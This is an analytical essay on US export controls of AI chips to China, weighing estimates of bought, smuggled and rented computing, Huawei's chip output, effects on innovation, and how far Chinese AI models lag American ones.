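The Bureau of Industry and Security has now largely abandoned its old position. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

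The threshold is 12 million points on the performance score from the 2022 controls. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000 (2,000 × 8), and the limit is equal to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ H100s}$$

This limit is low by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, and the same run would have taken about five months on 750. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers facilities that share work over a network, so data centre operators cannot treat linked sites as separate.

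A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

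The rule could allow a good deal of renting. Officials will consider applications case by case, without presuming that they should refuse. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, need no licence under the new control on data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that many of these systems now use large transformer models, the same basic design as a language model, so officials will have to judge what a data centre is doing as well as which chips it has. The bureau's summary says the restrictions apply to overseas data centres, which suggests that the rule largely does not cover renting chips inside the United States.

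Amodei had told ChinaTalk that rented chips were less worrying than sold ones because the US could cut them off at once. The rule will test that claim. Data centres would lose income from Chinese customers, and their host governments may object. The bureau says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, which suggests it expects some resistance.

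### Measures before Congress

The bureau issued the rule under its existing powers and could withdraw it in the same way. The Remote Access Security Act would put the principle into law by extending export controls to the use of controlled chips through the cloud. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* supports a further step, a "know your customer" duty for cloud companies to verify who is using their computers and report it to the government, which both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed. These reports would at least replace the present guesses about rented computing with figures.

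Both parties pressed for tougher action when Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee in December. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked in her opening statement why the government had let Huang increase Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

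### The total

The estimates below cover the period to about the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Route | ChinaTalk's estimate | 90 percent range | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | – |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 660,000 (Epoch AI) |
| Renting | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 670,000 (King) |
| **All American chips** | **1.94 million** | | **1.79 million, with ChinaTalk's figure for legal purchases** |

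The low ends of the three ranges add up to 1.2 million and the high ends to 3.7 million, though the three estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. Chinese companies therefore almost certainly had access to more than a million H100-equivalents of American computing power. It is less clear whether a million were inside China. Legal and smuggled chips total about 910,000 on ChinaTalk's figures, or 1.12 million with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. The H200s Nvidia sold in autumn 2026 would add about 100,000, many of which may be in Hong Kong.

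With Chinese-made chips included, ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million. A colleague's separate estimate, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (the second article of that name), works backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and reaches almost the same number, though he warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The one official figure for comparison comes from a reader's comment, which says a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 does roughly one petaflop, or a quadrillion operations a second, with 16-bit numbers. If the speech used that measure, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips inside China. If it counted 8-bit operations, the figure equals about half as many H100s.

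China's chip total is divided among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and many other companies, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. King puts the holdings of the main American cloud companies at about 16 million, eight times the American computing power that China could use by any route. The two figures overlap, because some of the chips that China rents belong to those same cloud companies. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the US and about 10 percent is in China, including China's own chips.

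The American total is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone had about as much computing power as all the American chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented by the end of 2025. If one million chips is the level that matters, the controls had already failed to keep China below it, but they may still have helped preserve a large American lead.

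### Have the controls ever been well enforced?

Amodei's claim is about "well-enforced" controls, and the US has not yet had any that covered all three routes. In the first year China could buy the H800. After that it could buy the H20, while smuggling grew. From April to July 2025, when the H20 also needed a licence, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips, according to a *Financial Times* report that Epoch AI cites. The US then allowed sales again, first of the H20 and later of the much more powerful H200. Throughout, Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad than they could legally buy. American rules have seriously restricted renting only since November 2026, and existing services have until February to obtain a licence.

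The leaks therefore do not refute Amodei's claim, since he never said that loose controls would be enough, but the record has not confirmed it either. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" but also blamed loopholes for keeping Chinese laboratories close behind. China's small share of the world's computing power is only partial evidence of that success, because Chinese companies also have much less to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Without controls they would surely have bought more American chips, but nobody knows how many more.

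Supporters of export controls can excuse any failure by saying that the control was not "well-enforced". Good enforcement has to be possible, and restricting one route can increase the use of another. Epoch AI thinks that the H20 ban gave Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips and that demand for these seemed to fall when the US lifted the ban. The rule on renting could increase that demand even more, because it threatens access to perhaps a million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies lose most of that access and smuggling does not rise to replace it, Amodei will have his first good evidence that controls can be enforced at the scale his argument requires.

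## China's own chips, and whether the controls speed them up

Even if the US stopped all American chips from reaching China, Chinese companies could still buy Chinese ones. Amodei dismissed this possibility in a footnote because he considered Huawei's chips too weak and perhaps too few. Both points still hold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, and that Huawei's chips will supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

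### What limits Chinese production

An AI chip is a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data.

Factories print logic dies on silicon wafers with lithography machines. China cannot buy the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. This is slow and expensive, and it packs transistors less densely. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until 2030, because China's own advanced machines probably won't be ready before then.

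SMIC also has to discard many dies. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of usable dies (the yield) is roughly

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ is the area of the die. Suppose there is one defect for every five square centimetres. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and 26 percent of such dies would work. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 4 square centimetres, and 45 percent of those would work. The defect rate here is invented, but Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason why Huawei switched to smaller dies.

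Even so, HBM is scarcer than logic dies, because CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to make it in volume. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) calculate in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026.

Until now Huawei has relied heavily on foreign parts. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted them in December 2024. Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, and breaks down that year's production as follows:

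| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one in six of these chips use Chinese HBM. One way around the shortage is to use slower memory, as the 950PR does, which is good enough for processing a user's prompt but not for generating a long answer. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

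Each chip is also weak. The 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by linking far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its current system links 384, and one due at the end of 2026 is meant to link 8,192, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how well the larger system works. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

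China has other AI chip suppliers besides Huawei. According to figures from the research firm IDC, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. Many of these chips are even weaker than Huawei's. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E is roughly comparable to the H20 but has less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth. The smaller designers also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM.

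Amodei was therefore right that Chinese chips could not compete with American ones in 2026, but China might still make enough of them for very powerful AI. Huawei's production for the year amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If a million were enough, a single Chinese developer would need a little more than one year of Huawei's output. But many companies share the chips, and a third of the chips contain foreign memory that will be hard to replace.

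### The 4 percent and elevenfold estimates

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce "just 4%" of Nvidia's aggregate compute that year and 2 percent in 2027. Both figures match those in McGuire's study, which multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their arithmetic performance. He took the performance from the two companies' published plans but had to assume the quantities:

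| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, median case | – | under 3% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Anthropic used McGuire's aggressive case without saying that it was one. This makes its argument look slightly weaker than his median case would, and the choice turned out to be sensible. McGuire called 800,000 chips in 2025 double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now estimates the same number for that year. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei midway between McGuire's two cases and Nvidia below his assumption, and again arrives at just under 4 percent.

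The 2 percent estimate for 2027 is less certain. Four million Huawei chips would be 40 percent as many as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's average chip would have to be about 20 times as powerful as an Ascend 950. For that, Nvidia would have to deliver its next generation on schedule, and Epoch AI cites reports that the densest systems of that generation have been delayed until 2028.

Measuring output by arithmetic also favours Nvidia. When a model writes an answer, the chip's memory bandwidth often matters more than its arithmetic speed, and Huawei is less far behind in bandwidth. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2028 at 1 percent of Nvidia's by arithmetic but 3.2 percent by memory bandwidth.

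The 4 percent figure compares two manufacturers and leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, the smaller Chinese designers, and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Anthropic's other figure, the elevenfold American lead under tighter controls, compares the two countries. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" without specifying the year or the kind of chips, so the best way to check it is to compare it with other estimates.

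- By number of chips, the US lead was only about threefold at the end of 2025, 14.3 million against 4.6 million, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. American chips are more powerful on average, so the lead in computing power is larger.
- By computing power, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the lead at roughly tenfold. Epoch AI's breakdown of the computing power added since 2022 implies sevenfold.
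- For chips made in 2026 alone, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated a lead of 21 to 49 times if China received no American chips, legally or otherwise. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

Elevenfold is therefore a plausible figure for all the chips each side can use, but a low one for new chips under a perfect embargo. The delay grows more slowly than the lead. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a sevenfold lead in compute implies a delay of 17 months and a 25-fold lead implies one of 28 months. The exact figure matters less than the Institute for Progress's range for the H200, which shows how much of the lead depends on American policy.

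### A protected market for Huawei

Critics argue that the controls backfire because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can use the income to improve its products. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Its customers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a claimed 95 percent before the controls to 55 percent in 2025, by IDC's count.

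The news site Forkast reports that the investment research firm Bernstein expects Chinese companies to supply 55 percent of China's AI chip market by 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023, and to have more capacity than the country needs by 2028. This forecast is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's unless Chinese demand stays modest, in which case China could make all the AI chips it needs and still have far fewer than the United States.

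Beijing also helped create this protected market by blocking imports of the H20 and later limiting those of the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the US decision to sell H200s helps Chinese AI companies in the short term but does not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow that drive.

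The memory shortage weakens the objection further. McGuire reports that Huawei can't make enough 910Cs to meet demand, so Nvidia's absence brings it more customers than it can serve. Extra revenue may pay for research, but CXMT can't yet make the HBM that Huawei needs.

The controls could help Huawei most with its software. Nvidia's software is better partly because the leading AI companies constantly push it to its limits and report what breaks. Epoch AI says Huawei could benefit in the same way if Chinese labs had to work with its chips, but adds that these labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

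### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best-known measurement comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of the lists of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when the US government added a Chinese customer of an American supplier to one of these lists, affecting 156 suppliers. For each occasion, they compared the supplier's share price, from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after, with the price that general market movements would predict.

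The shares fell by 2.5 percent more than predicted. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all suppliers together $130 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues also followed the suppliers for three years and compared them with similar-sized firms in the same industry that sold to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers cut ties with 50 to 75 percent more of their unlisted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed ones. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the US or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell, but capital spending did not fall significantly.

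These results are weaker evidence about Nvidia than critics sometimes assume. Most of the listed customers were in telecommunications, transport and electronics, and the data on share prices and company accounts stop in the year the AI chip controls began. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with demand in the US, so losing a Chinese order costs it much less than it would cost a supplier with spare capacity.

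*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, models a much broader break, in which all semiconductor trade with China stops. It estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Most of these sales would go to companies in allied countries, including $21 billion to South Korean firms. Mainland Chinese firms would gain $9 billion.

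A company that loses revenue may also spend less on research, but so far there is little sign of this. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, an author of the New York Fed study. It accepts that the controls reduced sales, but argues that the important question is whether American firms stay ahead of their competitors, and that the greater danger is foreign suppliers replacing American ones in China.

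Crosignani and colleagues found that after earlier US export controls, listed Chinese companies turned to new Chinese suppliers and bought more from existing suppliers outside the US. For example, Chinese firms bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted the exports several years later.

### Chinese innovation under controls

Whether controls make Chinese companies more inventive is hard to measure, because that requires knowing what they would have done without controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The government proposed controlling 77 categories of physical goods, then dropped 18 after a review. The paper follows Chinese companies up to 2013, comparing those that had imported the controlled goods with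 those that had imported only the dropped ones.

Imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5 percent from the US and by 55.4 percent from all countries combined, so other countries did not make up for the lost US supply. Compared with the other group, the affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents in the controlled technologies rose by 65.1 percent. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361 percent.

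The last number reflects a small absolute increase, of 0.07 patents per supplier a year from a base of about 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to reconstruct who supplied whom from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. When they matched similar companies one to one, the effect on research spending lost statistical significance, but the effect on patents remained significant.

A company can also patent more without replacing what it lost. The affected companies' sales fell 3.4 percent relative to the others', and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research raised productivity in the long run.

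By contrast, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found that US sanctions in a technology reduced the patent output of Chinese firms with American collaborators, and also of American firms with Chinese ones. The damage was smaller where Chinese firms already held many patents or where their sector was close to the American frontier. The two studies are compatible, because losing a foreign part gives a company a reason to develop its own even if losing foreign collaborators deprives it of knowledge. China is far from the frontier in advanced chipmaking, so the World Bank's results suggest that the controls do more harm there than in most sectors.

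Supporters of the controls reply that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national semiconductor fund years before the controls, and that Chinese AI companies are still short of chips. Those dates show that the government did not need the controls as a motive, but private companies may have needed them. In the study of the 2007 rule, private companies accounted for most of the response. Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to help Huawei fix its chips while they could freely buy Nvidia's.

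*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study of chip performance, argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading and that the present gap is unlikely to last. CSIS supports the controls but thinks they can "at best slow and disrupt" Huawei and SMIC. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he aimed to make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

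The backfire argument applies much better to controls on chips than to controls on the machines that make them. Selling Nvidia chips to China could take customers from Huawei, but selling lithography machines would help Huawei's suppliers produce more. Someone could therefore support relaxing chip controls and tightening machine controls without contradiction. Fedasiuk and Torres want the machine controls to cover all of China and to stop foreign companies from servicing the machines already there.

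### Two years or ten

Ding's warning about a slow arrival of AI concerns the benefits of controls as well as their costs. He argues in ChinAI that the benefits would shrink, and that besides an independent Chinese chip industry there is a second cost: supply chains may move to where future American controls can't reach them. The comparison looks like this:

| | Benefits of controls | Costs of controls |
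|---|---|---|
| **AI matters within two years** | Large: China cannot replace the missing chips in time | Small: some lost sales, and Chinese substitutes that arrive too late |
| **AI matters after ten years or more** | Small: China has had time to build its own supply | Large: a stronger Chinese industry, and less American influence over it |

Nobody has to be sure of the date to choose a policy. Let $p$ be the probability that AI matters soon, $G$ the net gain from controls if it does, and $L$ the net loss if it doesn't. Controls are worthwhile on balance if

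$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the gain from the controls when powerful AI arrives early would be three times the loss when it arrives late, a 25 percent chance of early arrival is enough to justify them. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance must be more than 50 percent. So someone who doubts Amodei's dates can still support his policy if they agree with him about how much is at stake.

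The bottom row may also understate how well controls can work. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, grants that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s. But it argues that robust controls on key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s.

Amodei's dates now fall nearer the middle of this comparison, because his critical period ends between 2029 and 2031. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least seven times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In that scenario, China would have its millions of chips without buying or smuggling any, and export controls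 could at most preserve the American lead.

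## Whether fewer chips mean weaker Chinese models

The United States has roughly seven to ten times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. At the rate of progress Amodei guesses, fourfold a year, a sevenfold shortage should put China 17 months behind. A four-month delay would imply that China had nearly two-thirds as much computing power as the US, since $4^{4/12} \approx 1.6$.

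Individual models show the same puzzle. Epoch AI estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025. OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, and xAI about 120 times as many for Grok 4, though Epoch AI calls both figures speculative. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi gets 145, Grok 147 and GPT-5 150. OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi's score less than seven months before Kimi's release, whereas having a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute should have put Moonshot two years behind.

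### Measuring the gap

Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained V3. The two models' release dates were only six months apart. Amodei also thought Sonnet was still clearly better, so by his own account DeepSeek was further behind than these dates suggest.

Most later estimates are based on finding the first rival to reach a given model's test score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months but does not explain how he measured it.

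| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and American models, by training date | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Graylin | 2026 | Chinese and American models | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
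| Barry | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Best Chinese open model and best public closed models | 3 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. For V3 alone, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a lag of 9.8 months, because V3's score on Artificial Analysis' main index matches that of Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses other tests and finds V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which came out only seven months before V3.

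*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, or on material that closely resembles them, whether or not they mean to.

The gap also differs between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models are about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones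 do, and their limit doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}$$

Most of these comparisons are between open and closed models, not between countries. The leading open models are Chinese, but Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so, China's best models are closer to the frontier than its open ones.

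Unreleased American models have the opposite effect. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scores slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index, though within the margin of error. It came seven and a half months after o3's release but more than 11 months after the announcement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so a measure that counts only publicly available models leaves it out. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders do not know how good they are.

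In late 2026, then, Chinese models were about three or four months behind on general public tests and probably further behind on private or specialised ones. Graylin's estimate of two to three months is at the low end, close to the 64-day lag Raschka finds for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out.

### Efficiency under scarcity

One explanation is that the shortage itself taught Chinese companies to use chips better. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested this before R1 came out. In *China’s DeepSeek Shows Why Trump’s Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*, Cowen (2025) writes that the controls hampered China's use of good chips, which benefited US national security, but also sped up the development of AI that does without such chips. He left open whether the trade-off was worth it. Marcus was more critical, and wrote that the controls had perhaps "forced" China towards important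 efficiency gains.

Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause. He argues that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies, and that its engineers are simply very talented. But if DeepSeek was hardly short of chips, the controls had done little to hold it back by January 2025. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that the controls were "actually working", and with DeepSeek's own complaint about the chip bans.

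The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a defence of the controls from the same week, concedes more. It accepts that DeepSeek had to look for tricks to get the most from its hardware, but replies that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90 percent of their computing power. It argues that researchers with plenty of chips work on different problems, and that this is how OpenAI arrived at the reasoning models that DeepSeek then copied.

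Chip scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on. Its careful scheduling of data exchange was especially valuable on the H800 because that chip has slow links. It is much less clear that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive overall, since its mixture-of-experts design also saves money for companies with plenty of chips.

The persistently small gap is also hard to explain by efficiency, since American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods while keeping their own methods secret. Chinese companies would have to keep finding savings that the Americans lack or don't bother to use, while having fewer chips for experiments.

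A lab may need fewer resources to follow than to lead, because it can skip many of the expensive experiments that showed the leaders what works. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". He credits the company's execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments.

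This would fit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's high estimate for catch-up progress, 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a sevenfold shortage would cause a delay of six to eight months, close to Epoch AI's average. But part of that speed may come from learning directly from the leaders' models.

### Distillation

Distillation saves a follower some of the most expensive work. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, host Sebastian Mallaby gives the example of physics. A company that wants its model to solve advanced physics problems may have to pay physicists to write problems and work through the solutions. Once that model exists, a rival can ask it the questions and train on its answers.

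Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories use distillation on a large scale, creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around bans on Chinese users by Anthropic and other companies. It says that OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned the practice. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who called distillation a shortcut that spares companies from building their own supply of training data, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it a "back door". Anthropic separately complains that Chinese companies use American models as tools in their own research, which also depends on access to the models but is not distillation.

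Graylin doubts that most Chinese advances come from copying. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, he writes, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He adds that nearly all laboratories distil their own and each other's models. American companies can detect Chinese companies distilling their closed models because those models run on the owner's computers, whereas a Chinese company cannot see what others do with a model they have downloaded. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, presented a model as its own, but it turned out to be a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

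These facts show that Chinese laboratories have plenty of talent and that copying goes in both directions. But they don't show how much any particular Chinese model owes to distillation, and neither do Anthropic's allegations, which include no estimate of how many months distillation saves.

Chris McGuire, Mallaby's guest and a former White House official who helped write the controls, points out that distillation speeds up some parts of training but does not provide the chips needed to serve users. A company also cannot distil a model it cannot access, so distillation would do less to close the gap with unreleased American models. But McGuire thinks distillation becomes more useful as American models improve, which partly offsets the advantage the US gets from using AI to build better AI.

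Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, missed its plan to release GLM-5.5 in November, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough for those safeguards to help delay a flagship model. But Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an older and smaller model, and says the new model's design lets it perform like models about three times its size.

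### Controls that take years to bite

Supporters' third explanation is that most of the controls' effect is still to come. The Foundation for American Innovation measures the effect from October 2023, when the US closed the loophole for the H800. New generations of chips take two to three years to develop and deliver, and until they arrive a Chinese company can make up for older chips by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity. The performance limit stays fixed while the best chips improve, so the controls exclude China from a growing share of the world's computing power. The chips that Chinese companies stockpiled also wear out.

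McGuire argues that having fewer chips hurts Chinese developers gradually. He says DeepSeek's success did not surprise him, because in early 2025 a company could still build a good model with relatively few chips. As training runs grow, he says, staying six months behind takes more and more computing power. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips in the country to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time, unless the US sells it many more.

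The available estimates make this plausible. The largest training run projected for 2028 would use about three million H100s for three months. China had the equivalent of perhaps 1.8 million within its borders at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output would add 0.9 million. Even if every Chinese company pooled its chips, they would fall slightly short without further supplies, and no single company has more than a fraction of the total. A smaller run could still produce a model only months behind, as Moonshot's did.

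So far the model gap has not grown as supporters predicted. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only "temporarily", and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Almost two years later, several Chinese companies were still making them. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was half as far behind in November 2026. Epoch AI's average gap for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but the gap AISI measured in cybersecurity narrowed.

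McGuire can reply that smuggled and rented chips spared China the shortage he had in mind. That would explain why the controls have had limited effect so far, but a prediction that they will have more effect later needs a date, and his is fairly specific. If Chinese models are still three or four months behind at the end of 2028, and China has not obtained many more American chips, he will have been wrong about how much chips matter.

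### What a few months are worth

Mallaby supported the controls in a 2022 *Washington Post* essay. His doubts began with DeepSeek and had grown by the time of the podcast, which he recorded after a visit to China. He estimates that China is three to six months behind and says this hardly matters, because putting AI to use takes longer than that. A law firm, for example, has to get its clients' consent to use AI on their data, protect that data from hackers and fit the model into its work. A country that does these things faster could get more out of a slightly weaker model.

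Mallaby says people in Silicon Valley supported the controls partly because they expected AI to start improving itself, which would give the first country to reach that point an unbeatable lead. The head of one major laboratory told him that the US only had to slow China down for three or four years, and then "we're done". Mallaby now finds this far too simple. He grants that AI writes much of the leading laboratories' code, but says better code does not remove the obstacles to using AI elsewhere.

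McGuire answers that the Biden administration's case never depended on such an explosion. Some officials were certain that more computing would keep producing better models, while he considered it a strong possibility. They all thought the controls were worth having either way. He accepts that adoption matters, but says this makes a lead in models more valuable, because if China adopts AI faster and has equally good models, the US is behind. He thinks no advantage in adoption could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

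On the present gap, Mallaby has the stronger argument, because McGuire's strongest claim is about a lead several times larger than the one he was defending. Graylin gives a military example in which a three-month lead in releasing models would also be worth very little: approving a model for sensitive American military use can take over 12 months, and the US reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

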